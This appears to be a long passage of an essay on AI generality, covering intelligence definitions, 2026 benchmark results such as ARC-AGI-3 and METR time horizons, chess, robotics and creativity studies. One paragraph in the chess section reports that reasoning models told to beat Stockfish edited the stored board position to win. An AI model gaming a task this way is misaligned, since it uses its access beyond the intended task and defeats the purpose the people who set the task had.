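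Goldfeder and colleagues take this to mean that a truly general learner is impossible, and that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. The theorem is correct, but its average gives most of its weight to problems with no pattern, which nobody needs to solve. A learner could do well on every problem with the kinds of regularity found in the real world and still be no better than chance on the theorem's average. The point about energy depends on tasks competing for it, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. A person who can read, for example, doesn't have to learn to read again to study law.

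Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. His claim is only about what a brain could learn in principle. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither general nor universal intelligence, because real brains have finite memory, time and attention.

### Two ways to make "general" precise

Universal intelligence has an exact definition, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. In words, it is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

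Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

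The formula gives more weight to simple environments, which avoids the No Free Lunch problem and lets an agent that expects patterns do better than one that doesn't. Deep Blue would earn credit for chess and very little else. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible, arguing that no finite system could do well in so many environments, but a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. A more serious problem is that no general method exists for calculating K, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure K, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed that an awkward choice can make almost any behaviour look highly intelligent.

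Legg and Hutter's formula also ignores how an agent came by its abilities. A machine with a stored answer for every situation would score as well as one that worked the answers out. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes learning the central idea and defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". Chollet's full formula is long, but a simplified version is

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

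Generalisation difficulty is how much the test situations differ from anything the learner has met. AlphaZero excels at chess, but its 44 million practice games make the denominator of Chollet's measure very large. The measure is close to Yudkowsky's demand for efficiency, but it counts knowledge and experience rather than computation.

The formula adds prior knowledge and experience together, so a learner with nine units of knowledge and one of experience scores the same as a learner with one unit of knowledge and nine of experience. In the platform-game experiments, people who finish in two minutes look like brilliant learners until the formula accounts for what they already knew about keys, doors and ladders. Nobody knows how to measure all that knowledge, so the formula can't yet be used to tell whether people learn more efficiently than machines or just start with more knowledge. To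 get around this problem, Chollet designed the ARC puzzles, which are meant to require only basic knowledge that every test-taker has.

Goldfeder and colleagues think Chollet's definition is closest to their own proposal, though they object to calling it general and to using people as the benchmark. They would judge a system by how fast it learns new tasks. They do not settle whether to measure speed by experience or by time, and the choice can reverse the result. For example, Lee Sedol needed a tiny fraction of the games AlphaGo did, but far more time.

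### Can minds be ranked on one line?

Both formulas produce a single number. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that any such number is arbitrary. Scoring overall intelligence requires dividing tasks into kinds and deciding how much each kind counts, and many equally reasonable schemes would give different scores.

Suppose one system scores 90 for language and 20 for movement, and another scores 50 and 70. These results don't determine how much each ability should count, so the evaluator has to choose. If the two abilities count equally, the second system scores higher overall, by 60 to 55. If language counts for 70% of the total, the first scores higher, by 69 to 56.

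They also reject human ability as a neutral standard. People can remember only a few things at once, lose skills quickly, and would achieve almost none of their goals in the deep sea or interstellar space. They can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A dolphin that judged people by their echolocation would be making the same mistake as a person who calls a self-driving car stupid because it can't play chess.

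One objection is that psychologists rank people with a single IQ score, which works tolerably well because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that this pattern holds within one species and need not hold for a language model.

Their argument still allows some comparisons that aren't arbitrary. A mind that is better than another at everything ranks above it, however the abilities are weighted. They also accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. But they rule out a single scale with narrow AI at the bottom, human intelligence in the middle and superintelligence at the top.

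### Disagreements about words and about facts

Much of the argument between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general". Both accept that people can learn a large but finite number of things and that machines are much better at chess. If everyone said "broad" instead, most of that argument would disappear. Similarly, whether Carlsen is "good at chess" depends on whether "good" means compared with other people or with Stockfish.

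Other parts of the dispute are factual. Goldfeder and colleagues predict that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is very unlikely to beat a specialised system at either job. Engineers could test this by building both kinds of system and comparing them. AlphaFold, their main example, shows that specialising works, but it doesn't show that a broader system would have done worse.

How far human learning reaches is also a factual question, and the platform game provides some evidence for each side. People took about eleven times as long when all the visual clues were removed, as one would expect if evolution and upbringing had prepared them for a particular kind of world. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and had great trouble finishing it themselves after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. But many players did finish the game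 without visual clues, some by memorising it, so an unfamiliar world slowed their learning without stopping it.

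## Do general-purpose AI models have the breadth that narrow systems lack?

An engineer has to modify a chess engine before it can do anything else, but a large language model can attempt a new task as soon as someone describes it. A single trained model can already do a wide range of tasks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a program can operate ordinary computer software. The model can also fill in tax forms and format legal documents.

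OpenAI may have prepared the model for all of these tasks, in which case its range is very wide but it might still fail outside that range. Several tests from 2026 therefore used games that were new to the models.

### How one model covers many domains

In pretraining, a language model has a single task, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. For each token, training reduces the penalty

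−log p

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.11 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01.

Predicting text well takes skills from every domain people write about. For example, a model must be able to do arithmetic to reliably complete "The meal cost £340 before tax at 20%, so the tax was £" with "68". Predicting the next line of a computer program takes some grasp of what the program is for. Developers mix texts of all kinds throughout pretraining, which guards against catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills as a model learns new ones.

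Pretraining fixes a language model's weights, but the model can still learn within a session because it computes each new token from all the text so far. If a user writes that "blick" means red and "dax" means square, the model can use both words in its next answer. It can also learn from feedback. When a move in a game fails, the record of the failure becomes part of the input for the next move. KataGo needed retraining on thousands of positions to defend against ring attacks, whereas a language model can respond to a single sentence of warning. But a session holds a limited amount of text, and what the model learned is lost afterwards unless software saves it.

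Models also use outside tools. The software around the model runs certain outputs as commands and adds the results to the session. A model can therefore get a chess move from Stockfish or a protein structure from AlphaFold, with the accuracy of the narrow system. This is fine for someone who just wants a good chess move, but comparing the model's play with that of a person who had no engine would mostly measure Stockfish's strength.

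### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a test based on co-founder François Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

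The designers tried to limit how much prior knowledge helps players. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, so a player cannot guess the goal from a key and a door. They do rely on very general expectations, for example that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

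The human standard comes from about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, the standard is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a system scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than this standard. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means people collectively, not that each person solved them all. Leaving out people who did not finish a level probably makes the standard somewhat harder to beat than the typical player's result.

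Scores rose very quickly.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Maker's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the higher November scores from ARC Prize's *Results*. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 presumably comes from its maker's setup, since the standard setup gave 79%. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an ARC Prize announcement with the lower score for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives the lower score for Fable 5.2.

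The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. In ARC Prize's Provider Adapter setup, the model's hidden reasoning stays available from one request to the next, and software condenses the session when it gets long. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported the effect of these two changes on GPT-5.6 in July. The changes mattered even more than how long the model reasoned for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than at maximum reasoning in the standard setup.

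Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different setups. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mistake and admits that TNW had made it too.

ARC Prize prefers the standard setup for comparing companies' models because it gives every model the same interface, and because it believes a truly general system should be able to succeed in it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. The human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and the adapter gives the model something similar without telling it anything about the games.

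In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could solve the games. Astra may have needed so few because of the compact notation it invented for each game, which appears in its notes. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" as part of a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms.

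People are still far cheaper. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay for more than a thousand human attempts at a game.

Smaller models can also do well with careful engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the foundation's annual competition that ran an open-weight model for nine hours on one graphics processor without internet access. The entry kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, and did not update its weights on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that another team won the competition with 72.56%.

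### New games or a familiar kind of game?

A high score on unfamiliar games may still reflect practice on similar ones. The foundation's paper describes how a developer can ask a model to generate puzzles like those in a test, solve them and check the answers, and then train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, little in the test is new to the model.

The foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. Those tests represent colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 used the correct numbering in its reasoning although nobody had told it the numbering or named the test. Claude Opus 5 raised a similar suspicion about the new games. It set a record on ARC-AGI-3 in July but improved much less on a private set of puzzle games, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

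Training of this kind probably explains some but not all of the rise. The scored games are private, and the designers rejected games that were too similar to each other, so a model that had practised thousands of grid games would still have to work out the rules of the next one. People also get better at new puzzle games by playing many others, and this isn't considered cheating. But improvement from such practice should count as near transfer, which is weaker evidence of how the model would cope with a new job or an unfamiliar city.

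The games are also simpler than most of life. Their rules never involve chance, every level has a definite solution, and nothing moves while the player is thinking.

### Games from an app store

In *AI GAMESTORE* (February 2026), Ying, Truong and colleagues tested models on a much wider range of games, played in real time. They adapted 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the Steam gaming platform. They gave 106 people 120 seconds each on ten of the games, and ran seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on all 100.

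Language models are too slow to play in real time, so the game paused every second while the model planned its next five sets of key presses. Two minutes of play therefore took a model 12 to 18 times as long as it took a person. The best model still reached only 8.5% of the median human score.

That figure needs some care, because it is a geometric mean. Ying and colleagues set the human median at 100 in each game, raised any score below 1 to 1, multiplied the hundred scores together and took the hundredth root. Very low scores pull such an average down sharply. Suppose a model scores 25 on 65 games and 1 on the other 35. Its ordinary average is 16.6, but its geometric mean is

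25^0.65 × 1^0.35 ≈ 8.1

In the actual tests, models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and typically reached 10–30% of the human score on most of the others, though they beat the median player at a few easy ones. They did worst at games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves.

The best models have changed a great deal since then. All seven models predate the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, and when that test launched a month later, the best scores were also close to zero. In the ARC games, later models overcame some of the weaknesses seen in the app-store games. Slowness is a separate problem, because the app-store games stopped every second to give the models time to think, and a cyclist or a nurse doesn't get such pauses.

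### Finding the rules in text

Testing models on games without pictures can help show what makes new games hard for them. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 games in which each observation is a short string of characters and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, knaves start telling the truth when knights outnumber them. Many games have a sandbox where players can experiment without using up their limited steps.

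The team ran the models between May and August 2026. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, but Gemini won 69 when the researchers gave it the rules in plain English. Gemini could evidently plan and keep track of these games well enough, and its main difficulty was working out the rules.

At least one person beat every game on a first attempt, but that is a high standard. The team recruited players through academics and puzzle-solving communities, and some played a single game for over an hour. The team did not report how many games a typical player would win, so Opus 5's 50 wins may be better or worse than an ordinary adult would manage. On levels that both people and Gemini completed, people averaged 49 steps and Gemini averaged 46.

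Battleday and colleagues also translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the older models in their study, beat all five in about as many steps as people took. Five games are a small sample, but the result suggests that much of the early difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 came from making sense of a coloured grid, and less from discovering rules. However, success at one kind of discovery did not guarantee success at another. A commercial agent built on Opus 5 scored 95.5% on the public ARC games but did no better than Opus 5 alone on the hardest text games.

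*Reason to Play* also used text descriptions, which may be one reason that, in May 2026, its reasoning models needed only about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. After that first win, people needed a median of 32 steps to win the level again, while the models needed between 45 and 88. Csaba and colleagues found that models often replayed their first winning route exactly, even when they had mentioned a shorter one in their reasoning. The larger models did this less.

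The tests disagree partly because they ran at different times and partly because they measured different things. A model may learn a new game about as efficiently as a person if it reads text and can take its time, but it does worse if it has to interpret moving pictures or loses its earlier reasoning between moves. The human baseline also varies, from the median member of the public to the best of many puzzle enthusiasts. By November 2026 the leading models were at least as efficient as ordinary people at learning one kind of unfamiliar game. None of the narrow systems in the earlier sections came close to that without training on the game first.

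### Software that writes software

In 2014 Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that attempts to create software that writes good software had failed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress at such work with a "time horizon". It has skilled people do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

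chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025. METR estimates that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

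A model with a 27-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a professional about 27 hours, or more than three working days. That does not mean it can be trusted with work of that length. If b were 1, the formula would give a success rate of at least 80% only for tasks of up to about 6.75 hours. The horizon is based on the time a professional needs, and the model itself often takes much less. The 2014 statement is now false, because software that completes half of such long tasks is well beyond what it allowed for.

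In the app-store study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all 100 games, then fixed bugs that automatic tests had found. A person played each game and asked for changes an average of 4.7 times, and the process took about half an hour per game. Players rated the games as moderately fun. So in February 2026, one general-purpose model could write games that other models of the time could barely play.

Software is an unusually favourable domain because a computer can run the code and check the result. The ARC foundation argues that today's reasoning models can automate work only where they have enough background knowledge and an exact signal of whether an answer is correct. Much the same conditions favoured AlphaZero. If the foundation is right, general-purpose models are broad because their makers have prepared them for many domains, and running a school would remain hard for them for the same reasons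 it is hard for a narrow system. METR found that models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score, which counts against the stronger forms of this view but doesn't show that they are improving equally fast at those tasks.

### Senses and bodies

Large-frame pattern recognition, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee describe it, draws on all the senses, so a text-only model could hardly compete with humans at it. Current general-purpose models also take in images and sound, and researchers have extended the same approach to robots.

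In 2023, Google DeepMind built a robot-control system called RT-2 by taking a model already trained on text and images from the web and training it further on recordings of a robot at work. The researchers wrote each movement of the robot's arm as a short string of whole numbers, so the model could produce movements the same way it produced sentences. The robot could then draw on knowledge from the web. When asked for something that could serve as a hammer, it picked up a rock. With objects and surroundings that were missing from the robot's training, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier system without the web training.

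Two years later, the company Physical Intelligence had a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never entered. By November 2026, a general-purpose model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was leading the robotics benchmark Ember-0. Mowshowitz reports that it scored 41%, up from the previous best of 20%, and was also faster.

That is rapid progress from a low starting point, but a score of 41% leaves most of the test undone. Robots also have far less data to learn from than language models do, because the internet is full of text but has few records of how hard to grip a wet plate. Touch is a particular problem because photographs don't show how slippery a plate is. A person clearing a table combines sight, touch, hearing and balance with little thought. Of the advantages that Brynjolfsson and McAfee claimed for people, this one has held up comparatively well, although the Zara manager in their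 example depends on it much less.

### Chess and the price of breadth

General-purpose AI models have a wider range than chess engines but play chess much worse. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, held a chess tournament for eight language models without access to engines. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the match, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1200 and Grok 4 at about 800. A player rated 1200 could expect to score about one point in 10,000 games against Carlsen, and Carlsen would lose nearly every game without a handicap to the chess engine Stockfish.

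Later models are much more capable and probably play better chess. The weakness also seems to come from the training rather than the type of network. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the kind of network that language models use and trained it only on chess, with ten million games that Stockfish had evaluated. The resulting model could do nothing but play chess, but it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess without looking ahead.

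Even a language model that matched Stockfish move for move would be much slower and more expensive to run. Suppose it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each move, at 100 tokens a second and a price of $10 per million tokens. A 40-move game would then take the model more than an hour and cost $4. Stockfish, taking one second a move on a home computer that draws 100 watts, would need 40 seconds and about a fiftieth of a cent's worth of electricity. Stockfish would still be much faster and cheaper if any one of these assumed figures were off by a factor of ten.

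Breadth gives a model options that a chess engine lacks, including some unwelcome ones. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told reasoning models to beat the chess engine Stockfish and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some of them edited the file that stored the position so that Stockfish was hopelessly behind. A chess engine could not do this because it can only output chess moves.

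The sensible solution is to let the language model call the chess engine. It then only has to write a short command for each position. It could even write an engine itself, as GPT-6 Astra did on a smaller scale when ARC Prize let it run code. For a maze patrolled by guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. A language model doesn't need to write its own chess engine, because Stockfish is free. If Stockfish's output shows that a move has thrown away an advantage worth two pawns, the language model can try to explain why to a beginner.

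## How do AI systems and people compare on tests of creativity?

In 2014, Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued for a human advantage based mainly on people's ability to come up with new ideas. Psychologists have tests for a similar ability, and researchers have been giving them to language models since about 2022. The best models now usually score above the average person and below the most creative people. They are much worse at producing many different ideas, because a model that answers the same question a thousand times tends to repeat itself.

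### The tests

In the Alternative Uses Task, people have a few minutes to list unusual uses for an ordinary object, such as a brick. Raters score the number of uses, the number of kinds of use, and their originality. Olson, Nahas and colleagues, in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (2021), measured originality by how rare each answer was in their sample. Tying up hair with a rubber band earned no points because more than 10% of people suggested it, while using one as dental floss earned three because fewer than 1% did. Such scores depend on who else takes the test and when. For example, using a paper clip to open a smartphone's card tray was once a rare answer but later became one of the most common.

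The same team devised a quicker test, the Divergent Association Task or DAT, which asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program looks up an embedding for each word, a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in billions of web pages. One can picture each list as an arrow. Words that people use in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", have arrows that point in similar directions. The distance between two words is

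100 × (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between their arrows. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 100 if they are at right angles. The DAT score is the average distance over all 21 pairs of the first seven valid words.

For example, the distances between the words "arm", "hand" and "leg" are 39, 36 and 50, which average 41.7. For "hippo", "tickets" and "violin", they are 100, 85 and 90, which average 91.7. On the full test, the average person scores between 75 and 80, and hardly anyone scores above 100.

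The third method is blind judging, in which readers rate poems or stories, or choose between them, without knowing who wrote them. This comes closest to how people judge real writing, but it is slow, and the result depends on who the readers are.

### What a score means for a machine

Olson and colleagues gave the DAT to 8,914 people to see whether it predicted other signs of creativity. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, its correlation with originality in the Alternative Uses Task ranged from 0.13 to 0.50, depending on the sample and the version of the task. When people took the DAT twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.73. A high score is therefore a modest but fairly stable sign of verbal creativity in people. The DAT's makers say on the test website's *Frequently asked questions* page that it measures "only a sliver" of creativity. They also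 count only a person's first score, because people who have seen the distances between their words can learn to inflate them.

Language models have probably been trained on papers describing the Divergent Association Task and on examples of high-scoring answers, since both are on the web. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) asked models to maximise their score on the "Divergent Association Task" without explaining what the task rewards. Most model families produced words that were further apart in meaning than those they produced with the ordinary instructions.

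More seriously, they found that a program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary outscored every family of models they tested. This is why Brynjolfsson and McAfee required new ideas to be good as well. The DAT works reasonably well in people because people find it hard to be random. One word brings a related word to mind, and a person has to resist the association. The program makes no such associations, so its high score isn't a sign of any other ability.

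The Alternative Uses Task has a similar weakness. The number of uses a person lists in two minutes reflects effort and fluency of thought, but a model lists as many as the instructions request. The correlations that support both tests also come from comparing people with each other, so they don't show that a model with a high score will be good at anything else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel gave the same reason about IQ tests.

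### Average people and creative people

Early results favoured the models. GPT-4 outscored 96% of people on the DAT in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023). In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, GPT-4 was also more original than people on the Alternative Uses Task and on a test of imagining the consequences of unlikely events.

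The largest comparison is less favourable to AI systems. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared the Divergent Association Task (DAT) scores of 100,000 people with those of models released between January 2023 and June 2025, using 500 answers from each model. GPT-4 scored above the average person and Google's Gemini Pro scored about the same. But no model reached the average score of the more creative half of people, and the top tenth were even further ahead. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-4 Turbo scored well below the original GPT-4.

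The gap between the models and the top half of people is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers picked the top half by their scores on this same test, so some people were in it partly by luck. Each model's figure is an average of 500 attempts, so good and bad luck cancel out. If human scores follow a bell curve, the top half average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.73 between one attempt and the next, they would average only about 0.58 on a second attempt. GPT-4 at its most random setting beat 72% of human scores, which also puts it about 0.58 above the mean. The top tenth would still average about 1.28 on a second attempt. These figures are rough, because the 0.73 comes from just 50 people, but they suggest that GPT-4 was about level with the more creative half and clearly behind the top tenth.

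Making models larger may not be enough to close that gap. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion adjustable weights. Larger models generally scored higher on the DAT, but each further increase in size raised scores less. The pattern was the same when the models wrote film plot summaries.

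Other comparisons contradict each other. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) lists eight published studies that gave such tests to both people and models. Models scored higher in four and people in two, and the other two were tied or mixed. The two studies in which people scored higher had only 42 and 20 human participants and used early chatbots. The studies also differed in their procedures and in how much effort people put in. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* adds that different measures of creativity correlate only weakly, so a model can outscore people on one measure and score below them on another without either result being wrong.

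In their own experiment, Domanti and colleagues gave the Alternative Uses Task to ChatGPT-4o and 81 psychology students, whom they divided into more and less creative groups. ChatGPT was more original than the less creative group but less original than the more creative one. Its scores clustered around the human average, while the students' scores spread widely above and below it. A manager who needs one decent idea might therefore do better with the model than with whoever happens to be available, unless the manager can pick the best of eighty people.

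### Adding appropriateness

Most psychologists say a creative idea has to be appropriate as well as new, and the DAT measures only newness. Nakajima and colleagues therefore designed a version in which the ten nouns must differ from each other but also relate to a cue word. Given the cue "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and seven others. Random nouns fail this test because they are unrelated to the cue.

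Every model produced words that were clearly more relevant than random ones. Smaller, cheaper models generally gave more varied answers, while the advanced models' answers were closer to the cue, often closer than people's usually were. The study had only 99 human answers, too few to tell whether people or models did better overall. But the result suggests that developers may have made the models more reliable in ways that also made their answers somewhat less novel.

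The scoring can also favour one side. Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, asked 24 students and 24 models to invent words and metaphors, such as "fur missiles" for angry small dogs. The models scored 0.52 and the students 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the students were not native speakers of English, and the scoring program was based on GPT-4. That program agrees well with human raters on the Alternative Uses Task, but AI judges vary in how closely they match people. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, had six general-purpose models and three trained people rate 1,103 ideas. The correlation between the models' average rating and the people's was only 0.50. A different judge could easily change a gap as small as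 the 0.04 between the students and the models.

### Poems and stories

Researchers can show readers poems by people and by machines without saying who wrote them, then ask readers to tell them apart and say which they prefer. This is the closest practical test of the 2014 claim that software had never written a true poem.

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published a test of whether people could tell a machine's poems from a person's. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for poems in the style of ten poets, including Chaucer, Emily Dickinson and Sylvia Plath, and used the first ones it produced without picking the best. More than 1,600 people read a mixture of these and real poems by the same poets, and guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A second group gave the machine's poems higher ratings on average. Few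 of these readers read poetry regularly, and Porter and Machery suspect that they preferred the machine's poems because they were easier to understand.

Experts have judged AI writing more harshly. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which stories by language models passed tests of creative writing three to ten times less often than stories by professional writers. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with writers trained on postgraduate writing courses. Both groups wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of award-winning authors, and readers chose between pairs of passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers were divided. After the team trained ChatGPT further on individual authors'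 complete works, the experts preferred its passages.

Software can write poems and prose that readers, sometimes including professional writers, accept as genuine. But in both studies the models were imitating existing styles. Dickinson had to invent her style before a model could copy it, and neither study tested whether a model could invent a style that later writers would want to copy.

Automatic scores are also inconclusive. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues measured how far apart in meaning the words of a text were, and found that human haikus and film synopses scored higher than GPT-4's. But the human haikus also strayed further from nature, the form's traditional subject, so their higher scores may have come from ignoring the rules. On a second measure, based on how hard a text is to compress, the models' synopses scored higher than the human ones.

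### Pools of ideas

These comparisons are between single answers or single lists. But a design team or a scientific field draws on many people's ideas, and a thousand good ideas are much less useful if they are all the same. Collective diversity is how much the ideas in a pool differ from one another.

GPT-4 can score well on the DAT because each of its lists may contain ten very different words, but it repeats many of those words from one list to the next, so additional lists add little variety. In the study of 100,000 people, about 70% of GPT-4's lists included "microscope" and 60% included "elephant". The most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists.

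In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) measured how writing with AI affects the pool of metaphors a group produces. They recruited 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers. The writers invented metaphors for four experiences, such as sitting through their most boring class, by completing the sentences "It feels like…" and "This is because…". One group worked alone. In the second group (AI ideation), GPT-4o offered each writer five metaphors with explanations, which the writer could use, change or ignore. In the third (AI refinement), writers had to produce their own metaphor before GPT-4o offered five explanations for it.

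The researchers turned each metaphor into an embedding, as the DAT does with single words. They then measured its similarity to the other metaphors on the same topic in the same group, using the cosine of the angle between its arrow and their average arrow. Suppose a metaphor's arrow points east, and the pool has two others, one pointing east and one north. Their average points north-east, so the similarity is cos 45°, or 0.71. If both others pointed east, the similarity would be 1. The table gives the average similarity in each pool, so a lower number means more diversity.

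| Condition | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI ideation | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI refinement | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The pool of metaphors became clearly less diverse when AI supplied the ideas. When AI only helped explain a metaphor the writer had already invented, the difference from working alone was small enough to be due to chance. But the explanations grew more alike, and when the researchers measured each metaphor together with its explanation, both AI groups were less diverse than the group without AI.

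Without AI, non-native speakers, who had 34 different first languages, produced a more diverse pool than native speakers. With AI ideation, that advantage became too small to detect. Dong and Yakura say AI erased it, but the change in the gap could have been due to chance.

A separate group of 351 people rated the metaphors from 0 to 100 without knowing which had involved AI. Getting ideas from AI raised ratings for aptness and quality of explanation by about three to four points for both native and non-native speakers. Ratings for novelty and surprise rose by nearly five points for native speakers but hardly at all for non-native speakers. The gains in novelty were largest among the weakest metaphors. Each writer can therefore improve by taking the AI's suggestions, even though the metaphors as a whole become less varied as more writers do so.

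Clin Lai and colleagues at Penn State found a similar pattern when they compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with a chatbot. Partners took turns on the Alternative Uses Task and on storytelling. Two of the researchers described the results in McAuliffe's *Q&A* (2026), an interview published by the university. The human pairs came up with about ten uses per object and the mixed pairs with about twelve, but the chatbot's ideas were about 13 words long and the people's about three. The mixed pairs seemed more original at first, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for length.

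The human pairs' ideas were more varied than those of the pairs made up of a person and a chatbot, and the difference grew as they went on. Some of the difference is unsurprising, because every mixed pair included a chatbot while every human pair had two different people. But people's own ideas were also more varied when their partner was human. Lai suggests that people working with the chatbot may have been less engaged.

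### Can a model stand in for a crowd?

A company might hope to have a model play hundreds of people instead of recruiting them. Dong and Yakura tried this by writing a persona for every participant, with details such as age, education, first language and political views. They gave the personas to GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b, and asked for the same metaphors.

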